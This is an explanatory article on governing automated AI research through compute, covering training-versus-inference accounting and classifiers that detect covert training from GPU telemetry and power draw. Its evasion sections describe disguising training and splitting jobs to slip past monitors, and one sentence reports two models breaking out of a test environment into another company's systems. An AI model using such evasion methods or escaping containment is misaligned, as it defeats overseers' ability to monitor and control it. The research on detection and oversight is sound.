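# Workload verification and on-chip mechanisms for governing automated AI research

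## Chips, clusters and the problem of governing automated AI research

Workload verification and on-chip mechanisms are technical methods for finding out, and in some designs limiting, what AI chips are computing. Workload verification means checking what kind of job a group of chips is running, or whether the job matches what the operator has declared. On-chip mechanisms, which researchers call hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), are security or governance functions that a manufacturer builds into the chip, its low-level software or its enclosure. Most of the proposals were developed with export controls and very large training runs in mind. In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies also began asking for tools that could slow AI research done by AI systems. This is harder, and it is unclear whether on-chip tools can do it.

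### From chip to cluster

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, with many operations done in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images. Nvidia's H100, the usual example in the governance literature, has 80 billion transistors. Every AI chip runs firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. The manufacturer signs the firmware cryptographically, and an H100 verifies the signature when it starts up, using keys that Nvidia fused into the silicon. Whoever holds the signing key can therefore change how a chip behaves after it is sold, if someone installs the update.

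A server is a computer that holds several AI chips (commonly eight) and an ordinary central processor that sends them data and instructions. Very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connect the chips inside a server. Network cables and switches, which are usually slower, connect the servers into a cluster that can work as one system. Training a large model splits the work across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, so the links matter as much as the chips. A data center is the building that houses this equipment, along with its power supply and cooling.

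People measure compute, the processing these chips do, in FLOP or chip-hours. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Converting between them requires the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it reaches in practice. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the class of an H100, performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour if it sustains 40 percent of that peak. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. At the assumed rate, that is about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days.

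Cloud providers already log chip-hours for billing. A FLOP total must be either estimated, as above, or read from counters on the chip. The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). But Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who can use the firmware interface can access them.

### Why compute looked governable

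Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, though they credit earlier work, including a 2018 paper by T. Hwang. They argue that, of the technical inputs to an AI system (data, algorithms and compute), compute is the one policymakers could practically control, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

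Compute is detectable because large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that draw enormous amounts of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that around 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, which is few enough for a regulator to keep a list of them.

Excludability is the property of chips that matters most for slowing AI research. Whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others off it, for example by unplugging the network cable. A chip also has finite throughput, so one user's job displaces another's. Published algorithms have neither property. Once someone has downloaded a paper, copies cost almost nothing and nobody can recall them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

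Officials can count chips, and each chip has a measurable speed, memory and link bandwidth. Talent has no comparable measure, and citation counts are a poor substitute for one.

A fourth property strengthens the other three. Very few firms make the hardware, so a rule that binds them reaches nearly every buyer. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPU designs when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

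Their list of things compute policy might do already includes "changing the overall pace of AI progress", so the idea of pacing is not new. The main worry about it is not new either, since they name algorithmic progress as a limit on the whole approach.

### Progress that needs no new chips

Software-driven acceleration is faster AI progress that comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. It deserves serious attention in 2026 because AI systems now do a good deal of the work that produces such improvements. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems that get better at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. The paper's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton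 and Yoshua Bengio. The loop is fast on the software side because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

A better algorithm can double what a company gets from chips it installed last year, without requiring anyone to make or ship new ones. Export controls apply when a chip is transferred or crosses a border, so they don't cover this kind of gain.

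Automated AI research affects the properties that made compute attractive to govern to different degrees. A regulator can still see a data center but cannot tell from outside whether its cluster is running an improved training method or the old one. The FLOP count remains exact, but each FLOP yields more capability as algorithms improve, so a fixed FLOP limit permits more capability over time. Excludability holds up best, because a chip's owner can still switch it off however good its software has become.

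Hardware still matters to software research because testing ideas requires compute, and so does running the AI systems that do the research. Chan and colleagues list compute among the frictions that might hold back the feedback loop of automated AI research. They call the evidence mixed, with wide uncertainty about how far acceleration could go. If compute turns out to be a tight constraint, limits on the use of existing chips could slow software progress. Governance would then focus less on how many chips a company has and more on how it is currently using them.

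### How much of the research is automated

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research. Automation has gone furthest in coding. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025.

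The share of code written by AI is a weak measure of its role in research, since a person may still have made every important decision. In September 2026 Anthropic published a better measure, a prototype "R&D Automation Index" that uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", an AI system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude either led or collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work, and it did not reach AL5 in any measured area. About 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were at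 work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists for comparing laboratories. An AI rater that overrates AI contributions would inflate the share, but it would not so easily produce a rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months unless the rater or the records changed during that time. The upward trend therefore seems real beyond reasonable doubt, though the exact share seems uncertain.

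According to Mint's report on the same release, about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety work in one sample week in July. A mechanism that slowed all research jobs equally would slow safety work too.

### The request for tools

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full. The signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society may need the option to gain time. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." They ask the US government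 to support an international effort to develop them.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the letter's signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also do not name a tool, and the word "chip" does not appear in the letter. The case for hardware mechanisms is one response to the letter, and the signatories have not endorsed it.

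The "Pacing the Frontier" petition had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by August 4, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), a statement from US congressman Josh Gottheimer's office. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the petition as companies. Signatories made up 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind, according to a tally reproduced by thezvi that uses headcounts from LinkedIn. The timing probably helped the petition, since OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of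 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Nolan reports that experts think the companies want a government involved because a firm that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. Each company therefore mainly wants a neutral party to verify that the others have slowed down too.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, grouped the hardware-level proposals in the literature into 20 mechanisms and sorted these by purpose. Seven monitoring mechanisms show how someone is using compute. Six verification mechanisms let an outside party confirm that a claim about compute is true, ideally without seeing the model or the data. Seven enforcement mechanisms prevent violations or penalize them afterwards. Ansari also rates each mechanism's readiness on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D,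 and speculative. The table gives examples from the two ends of the scale.

| Function | Examples rated currently deployable | Examples rated as requiring R&D or speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud billing records; coarse power readings; workload classification where the provider cooperates | Counting FLOP on the chip |
| Verification | On-site inspection | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties |
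| Enforcement | Suspending cloud accounts; export controls; reporting duties | Off-switches inside the chip; remote slowing or disabling |

The functions depend on one another. An off-switch is of little use to an authority that cannot tell which cluster is breaking the rules, and even complete monitoring will not restrain an operator who does not mind being seen breaking them.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature and would take years to develop and deploy. Of the six mechanisms Ansari places at the core of a treaty regime, four require R&D: on-chip metering, proof of training, verifiable claims from a tamper-resistant security processor, and off-switches. The other two, physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment, are already usable. The maturity ratings are based on one author's reading of published work, without an expert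 panel, and secret programs may be further along.

Nearly all of these mechanisms are designed for training rather than inference, the running of a finished model. This may be the more important gap for automated research, because an AI agent that writes code and plans experiments is doing inference. Ansari finds governance of inference "almost entirely absent" from the literature.

### Customer, owner, state

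A mechanism that binds one party can be useless against another, and the difference lies mostly in who has the chip in hand.

A cloud provider controls the hardware and network its customers use, sees their billing records and can close their accounts. Ansari rates this kind of control as deployable today, and providers already use it for ordinary business reasons. A customer's best way to evade it is to split the work among several providers. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, calculated that training BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Providers that do not share information would struggle to notice.

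A data-center owner does not rent from a cloud provider, so cloud account controls do not reach its machines. The owner can also decline a firmware update, rewire the network or open the case. The security features on current chips help only partly, because Nvidia designed them to protect cloud tenants. Ansari quotes another RAND report, which says they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack." But an owner is usually a company, with employees who might talk, an electricity bill and assets that a court can seize. Much of the restraint on owners would come from law, with the hardware providing evidence.

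A state writes its own laws, can order its companies to cheat and can turn inspectors away, and it may have laboratories able to edit a chip's circuits. Ansari considers such editing too laborious to repeat across thousands of chips, and worries more about a backdoor that a state inserts during design or manufacture, which would be present in every chip. The proposed standard for states is therefore only that hardware be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a trace for inspectors to find, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards. States can also object more forcefully than customers or owners to a remote off-switch in imported chips, because it gives the exporting country leverage over the importer's infrastructure. Many governments would refuse to buy such chips.

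A frontier AI developer can rent computing capacity in one data center and own another. Chan and colleagues note that companies first use the systems relevant to automated research internally, and that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside the company knowing.

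## What counts as training, inference and automated experimentation

A rule that limits automated research must specify which computing jobs it covers. Regulators usually sort jobs into training and inference, according to what the chips compute. But whether a job is automated research depends on its purpose, and a chip does the same kind of arithmetic for a research agent as for a chatbot giving a customer a recipe.

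### The arithmetic of training and inference

A language model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine what text it produces. Training is computation that updates those weights. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed them to the model in batches that can hold millions of tokens.

Each training step begins with a forward pass. The chips multiply the batch by the weights of one layer after another until they reach a prediction for each next token, and they keep the intermediate results in memory. The training software then measures the error in the predictions. In the backward pass, the chips work through the layers in reverse to compute gradients, which measure how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller. Finally, a routine called the optimizer combines the gradients from all the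 chips and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, because each layer needs two calculations of that size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the gradients for its own weights. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The optimizer adds very little, since it runs once per batch.

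The *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) approximate training compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula suits large dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. It leaves out computation that grows with context length.

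For a dense model with 100 billion parameters, training on one token takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP. A batch of 4 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1.7 hours on one H100-class chip at 40 percent of its peak. Training on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. This can raise training compute from 6 FLOP to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but the European Commission lets developers exclude the recomputation from the total they declare. An accurate on-chip counter could therefore record about a third more compute than a developer correctly declares.

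Inference is running a model without updating its weights. It needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For the same 100-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer take 4 × 10^14 FLOP, or 0.4 seconds on one chip running at a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. In practice it takes longer, because the model generates its answer one token at a time and the chip spends much of that time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. The training step above uses about as many FLOP as 6,000 of these exchanges.

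### Automated experimentation as a pattern across jobs

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) sorts AI workloads into four stages of a model's life: design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) and deployment. The design stage, in which "researchers and engineers" try out architectures, algorithms and datasets, comes closest to research. But automated research runs across all four stages. An AI agent doing research is itself a deployed model, and in one afternoon it might design an experiment, train a small model, fine-tune another and evaluate both.

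Large-scale automated experimentation is better defined as a pattern across jobs, because no single job need look unusual: a person could have launched any of the same runs by hand. In this pattern, AI agents running as inference choose or write experiments, launch them as training runs or evaluations, and use the results to pick the next ones. It counts as large-scale if the jobs' combined compute use exceeds a set amount within a set period, both of which a regulator would have to specify.

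This definition is narrower than the one in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which counts any use of AI to carry out part of the research process, from generating ideas to analyzing results. The broader definition suits measurement, but a legal limit based on it would cover an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a plotting script.

The agents' own share of the compute can be large. About 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each processed 10 million tokens a day with the 100-billion-parameter model (both figures are assumptions), together they would use 6 × 10^22 FLOP a day, all of it for inference, and pass 10^25 FLOP in about five and a half months.

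### The hard cases

Computation and purpose often put the same job in different classes. The last column of the table lists evidence that could settle the purpose.

| Job | Class by computation | Class by purpose | Evidence of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Inference | Training | Whether the outputs feed a weight update |
| Fine-tuning | Training | Product work, safety work or an experiment | Who ordered the run and how they used the model |
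| Synthetic-data generation | Inference | Training, if a model learns from the data | Where the data went |
| Evaluation sweep | Inference | Safety testing, or choosing between experiments | Who or what acted on the scores |
| Research agents on an ordinary inference cluster | Inference | Automated research | The agents' logs and the jobs they launched |
| A thousand small training runs | Training | Automated research, or a search designed by people | What launched each run and read the result |

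In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the training software updates the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating rollouts takes only forward passes, even though their sole purpose is training. If every rollout is used in one update, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 FLOP, or 25 percent. If the developer generates 100 rollouts of equal length and learns from 10, generation takes 200 units of work and the update takes 60, so a regulator who counted only the updates would miss 77 percent of the run's computation.

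The Commission has dealt with this problem for synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote. For models that may pose systemic risk, developers should count the forward passes that produced any non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, and all 100 count. The same reasoning seems to cover rollouts. Synthetic data that anyone can download does not count, since nobody could reliably tell it from other public text.

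The Commission also lets developers leave out the compute used to train the larger model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Ansari lists distillation among the ways around compute thresholds. The smaller model could gain much of the larger model's ability while its own official compute total stays low.

Fine-tuning is training, but usually on a small scale. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, about 42 chip-hours, or one hundred-thousandth of the original run. An observer cannot tell from the computation whether the resulting model writes insurance letters or designs better training methods.

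Evaluation sweeps run one or many versions of a model through large sets of test questions. The Commission leaves out evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) when they are purely diagnostic. But if an agent tests 200 versions of a training method and builds the next 200 from the best scorers, it is using the evaluations to improve the model, even though each evaluation could be identical to a safety test. Heim and colleagues point out that a cloud provider needs access to a customer's code or data to confirm that the customer ran a particular evaluation.

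Research agents on an ordinary inference cluster are probably the hardest case to regulate. Inference servers commonly batch requests from many users, so one forward pass can process a research agent's tokens alongside a customer's. Purpose is then a property of each request rather than of the chip. Company boundaries do not help much either, because a laboratory can rent another company's model through its public interface. The seller then records the work as serving a customer, even though the buyer is doing research.

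The thousand small runs resemble an older problem that Heim and colleagues call structuring, a banking term for splitting a payment to stay below a reporting limit. They argue that a frontier training run would be difficult to structure. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to spread the run over more than ten large providers to stay below a threshold set slightly above current models.

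That argument does not apply to experiments. The parts of a split training run must be combined into one model, but a thousand experiments can stay separate because the agent only needs their scores. At 10^22 FLOP each, the experiments would total 10^25 FLOP, but each would take only about 7,000 chip-hours. Counting a customer's total compute use works better here because the total includes all thousand runs. Heim and colleagues note that this total is also an upper limit on any single workload, even if the provider cannot classify anything.

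Under the Commission's approach, exploratory research can be left out of a model's training compute total if it improves capabilities "only through lessons learnt by humans". This condition is hard to apply to automated research, because an AI agent may read the results and write the improved training code without any human learning the lesson. The general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so a strict reader could conclude that these experiments count. The Commission did not address this case when it wrote the exemption in July 2025.

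### Whether training and inference are converging

Some of these cases suggest that the line between training and inference is disappearing. Training already includes large amounts of inference in the form of rollouts. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on an intelligence explosion, attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding partly to models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. They also mention that developers might avoid the months a new training run takes by repeatedly improving the same model after its main run. If developers go further and continually update deployed models from the work those models do each day, a cluster might switch between inference and training every few minutes. Both can also run on the same chips, so owning a particular machine is weak evidence of which one a developer is doing.

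A weight update is still a physical event. During inference the weights in memory stay the same, so digital fingerprints of them taken at different times will match. Ordinary training has to keep intermediate results, compute gradients, exchange them between chips and write new weights. Even if inference takes 95 percent of the compute in a reinforcement-learning run, the remaining 5 percent has to run somewhere for the model to learn through lasting changes to its weights.

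The reply seems correct but is easy to overstate. The update can happen in a different building from the rollouts, so an inspector at the larger site might see only inference. Some methods also avoid the backward pass by making random changes to the weights, running forward passes and keeping the changes that score well. A legal definition of training should therefore refer to the change in the weights, whatever procedure produced it.

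An agent can also get better at research without any weight update, by keeping notes on which experiments failed or writing itself better tools. The argument that training and inference are converging matters less for automated research than it first appears, because even a perfect way to distinguish the two would classify the agents as inference, along with every customer-facing chatbot.

### Which rules can ignore purpose

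A regulator could write several rules purely in terms of computation or hardware, such as a monthly cap on the total FLOP or chip-hours an owner uses, or a limit on how many chips can work together. The United States briefly had a reporting rule of this kind under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. As Ansari describes it, the rule covered cloud clusters above 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100-class chips at peak speed, with networking above 100 gigabits per second. A ban on weight updates at a particular site would also fit this category, because it would apply whatever the purpose of the update.

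Applying a threshold on cumulative training compute, such as the EU's, also requires knowing which rollouts and synthetic data went into which model. It doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. Developers can record where outputs went, and an auditor can look for gaps in those records.

A rule meant to slow automated research without affecting other uses has to depend on what the computation is for. To exempt customer traffic, someone must separate it from the research agents' traffic, and to exempt safety research, someone must judge the purpose of the research. Even honest researchers might disagree about that purpose, because a technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them better products.

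A company could reserve one cluster for research and accept a cap on it. The regulator would then need no information about individual jobs there. However, the company would have a strong incentive to move its agents to the clusters that serve customers, where their work is hardest to distinguish from customers' work. A cap on all compute would remove that incentive, but it would also burden hospitals and schools that use the company's models.

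### Proposed indicators, and the missing classifier

No published classifier for automated AI research appears to exist. The classifiers that researchers have tested sort jobs by the kind of computation they run, some with high reported accuracy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists even general workload classification as unsolved. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote that developers still have to build systems to classify companies' compute use. They suggested one classifier for jobs as staff submit them to a cluster and another for the logs of internal agents. Both would run inside the company, with access that an outside inspector does not have.

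They also propose 14 indicators of research automation and its effects. The most relevant one here is how a company's compute is divided between pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. If automation increases, internal inference should grow relative to external deployment. Comparing the two helps separate automation from ordinary growth, which would tend to raise both. A related indicator is compute's share of total research spending, which should rise as AI systems take over work that people are paid to do. They suggest that companies list the actions AI systems may take without human approval, such as starting a training run.

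Each indicator can mislead. More efficient inference would lower the internal share even if the agents did more research, and companies may define the categories differently. If progress depends on one remaining human task, such as setting the research direction, automating that task could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the indicators. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues want third parties to corroborate the data. Compute figures are also commercially sensitive, and many frontier companies stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024. The paper therefore recommends confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals.

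Existing law requires less. California's frontier AI act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues concluded that current mandatory reporting frameworks either cover internal AI research inadequately or fail to specify which indicators companies must report. They recommend standardized reporting of how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They also want governments to develop ways to pause specific AI research workloads, which would require identifying those workloads.

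Company safety frameworks contain thresholds for research automation, but these concern a model's abilities or its effect on progress. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, applies to a model as useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". A company could decide that a model meets this threshold without measuring how much compute its agents use. No comparable limits exist for the usage indicators. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the proposed metrics as lagging proxies and finds that companies already reporting such figures have not set values at which they would limit the work.

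## Classifying workloads from power draw and other signals

Workload classification means using signals such as power draw, rather than a job's code or data, to infer what kind of job a chip is running. Existing classifiers can usually distinguish training from other workloads if the operator isn't trying to hide it. They are less accurate when the training is disguised, and nobody has published a test on a cluster as large as the ones frontier developers use.

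The idea entered policy debates in 2024, when Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks keep records and check identities under anti-money-laundering rules. Providers would help secure models, record compute use, verify customers' activities and cut off customers who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues argued that the data providers already collect for billing and maintenance would probably be enough to estimate a job's type and the compute it used. They left open how reliable these estimates would be if customers tried to evade them.

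Early results came from cooperative settings. Ansari reports that classifiers built on records from an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. But in April 2026 Ansari knew of no systematic test against evasion and no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power draw. Researchers have since begun to test evasion and publish false-positive rates.

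### From readings to a verdict

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier that uses nine readings recent Nvidia GPUs already provide. The readings measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in and out of the GPU over its connection to the server. Software collects them once a second without measurably slowing the job.

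A program first cuts the stream of readings into windows. A 30-second window of nine readings holds 270 numbers, which the program reduces to 166 summary measurements, called features. Most are basic statistics such as the mean, the spread and the highest value of each reading. Others describe how a reading changes over time, such as how closely power draw resembles its own value five seconds earlier. These matter because training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, which tends to leave a regular pattern.

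The features then go to a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees fitted to labeled examples. Each tree classifies the window through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power draw varies by more than a certain amount. Combining the trees' results gives an estimated probability that the window shows training. Whoever runs the classifier chooses the probability that triggers an alarm. A regulator looking for covert training might set it lower, and accept more false alarms, than a cloud provider that wants to keep its customers.

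Rahman and Tajdari classify workloads in two stages. The first forest uses all the features to separate AI jobs from everything else. The second separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power or memory use, because these depend heavily on the model and the chip. Simple rules do poorly at this second task. On an H100, they tried 286 non-training jobs designed to be hard to classify, and 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training.

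### Results on ordinary and disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari's data came from 1,404 runs on 9 GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data-center chip. Training made up 867 of the runs, including 421 that the researchers disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

On held-out runs, the classifier labeled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows correctly. It identified 98.9 percent of the training windows, and 97.4 percent of the windows it labeled as training were correct. It mislabeled 3.06 percent of the windows from other jobs as training. It performed almost as well on five-second windows.

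After training on eight GPU models, the classifier was also at least 99.4 percent accurate on a ninth that was not in its training data. A version trained on a single consumer GPU was often less than 50 percent accurate on data-center chips, so a regulator would need readings from a variety of chips, though not from every model on the market.

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they designed disguises to evade the existing classifier, then refitted it with the new examples. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected, as a range across families.

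| Round | Before refitting | After refitting, on disguises it had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | at least 99.6% |
| 5, evader knows the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The refitted classifier detected every disguise it had been fitted on. On new disguises its mean accuracy was 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent with the fifth round included. But a determined evader would use the best available disguise, so the lowest figures in the table matter more than the mean. An evader who knew how the classifier worked internally could hide more than half of the training in the hardest family.

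Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, which is a normal way to find weaknesses in security software. Releasing a classifier also gives evaders the knowledge that made the fifth round so difficult. A regulator could publish its general method and keep the fitted version secret, but it would then have to prevent leaks.

The results for several GPUs are more encouraging. Chips that train a model together must exchange data, and the pattern of those exchanges gave the classifier additional information. Frontier training needs thousands of chips, so it could be easier to detect than the small jobs that were hardest to classify.

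More detailed readings are available, but collecting them slows the workload. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses counters that record what happens inside individual GPU programs. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave identifies types of inference job with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but its debugging tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time. A one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours, which rules out continuous monitoring. Much of this slowdown probably comes from the tool rather than the counters. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes counter monitoring built into the GPU, with an average slowdown of 4.6 percent, but that design is meant to detect tampering with a computation and would require new hardware.

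### False alarms when covert training is rare

The classifier's alarms were correct 97.4 percent of the time, but on data in which more than half of the runs were training. Covert training would presumably be much rarer in a real fleet of chips, and most of the same classifier's alarms would then be false.

Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 chips, 1 percent of them are training covertly, and the classifier classifies each chip once. It correctly flags 98.9 percent of the 100 chips that are training, or about 99, and wrongly flags 3.06 percent of the other 9,900, or about 303. Only about one in four of the 402 flags is correct. If just 10 chips were training covertly, the classifier would flag about 10 chips correctly and 306 wrongly.

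Rahman and Tajdari's error rate also applies to each 30-second window. A day has 2,880 of these windows, so a chip doing permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day at that rate. Nobody could investigate them all, so a practical monitor has to combine windows, for example by raising an alarm only if most windows in an hour look like training.

Combining windows removes false alarms that are scattered thinly over many jobs. It does not help when they are concentrated in a few permitted jobs that consistently resemble training, because those jobs would trigger the alarm all day on every chip that ran them. A regulator could also look for groups of alarms on connected chips, since a serious training run would probably occupy many chips for days. Even then, an alarm is better treated as a reason to ask the operator for an explanation than as grounds for a penalty.

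### A probe outside the chip

A chip's own readings pass through software that its owner may control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by measuring electric current from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current about 10 million times a second, for five seconds per recording.

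Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier was a two-stage random forest with 30 features, most of which describe how fluctuations in current are spread across frequencies. It sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55 percent.

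The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognize. During an update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its current briefly dips. Very fast sampling was unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95 percent with 256 times fewer samples. This suggests that cheaper equipment could be enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. When a classifier learned from three disguises and was tested on the fourth, it detected at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four cases. In the remaining case it detected 48 to 88 percent, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule that searches for the weight update. They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they hadn't used to set the threshold.

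The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. To finish on time, an evader would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips. That is a serious burden for a frontier training run but a much smaller one for fine-tuning, where a job of 42 chip-hours would grow to about 140 at most.

Gargiulo and Kulp wrongly give 98.2 percent as Rahman and Tajdari's mean accuracy on unseen disguises. That figure is the overall accuracy, so the comparison makes the older method look more robust than it was.

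### Looking for departures from declared work

A verifier can also learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach, which it calls a signature check, on one H200. Kimpson recorded the chip's supply current for 23.4 hours while it ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. The detector learned only from recordings of that work, so it needed no examples of AI training or disguised work.

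The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, under each of five disguises. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, but every episode used the same type of disguise.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. It raised none while the chip was generating text, but with so little data the true rate during generation could be as high as six an hour.

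Kimpson also applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to his own recordings. The version they had hardened against disguises labeled every window of prompt reading as training. The ordinary version mislabeled only 2.4 percent of those windows, but it completely missed one of three hidden training runs. Differences in equipment and model size may explain part of this, but high accuracy in one laboratory evidently does not guarantee it in another, and a regulator using either classifier could not have known which error to expect.

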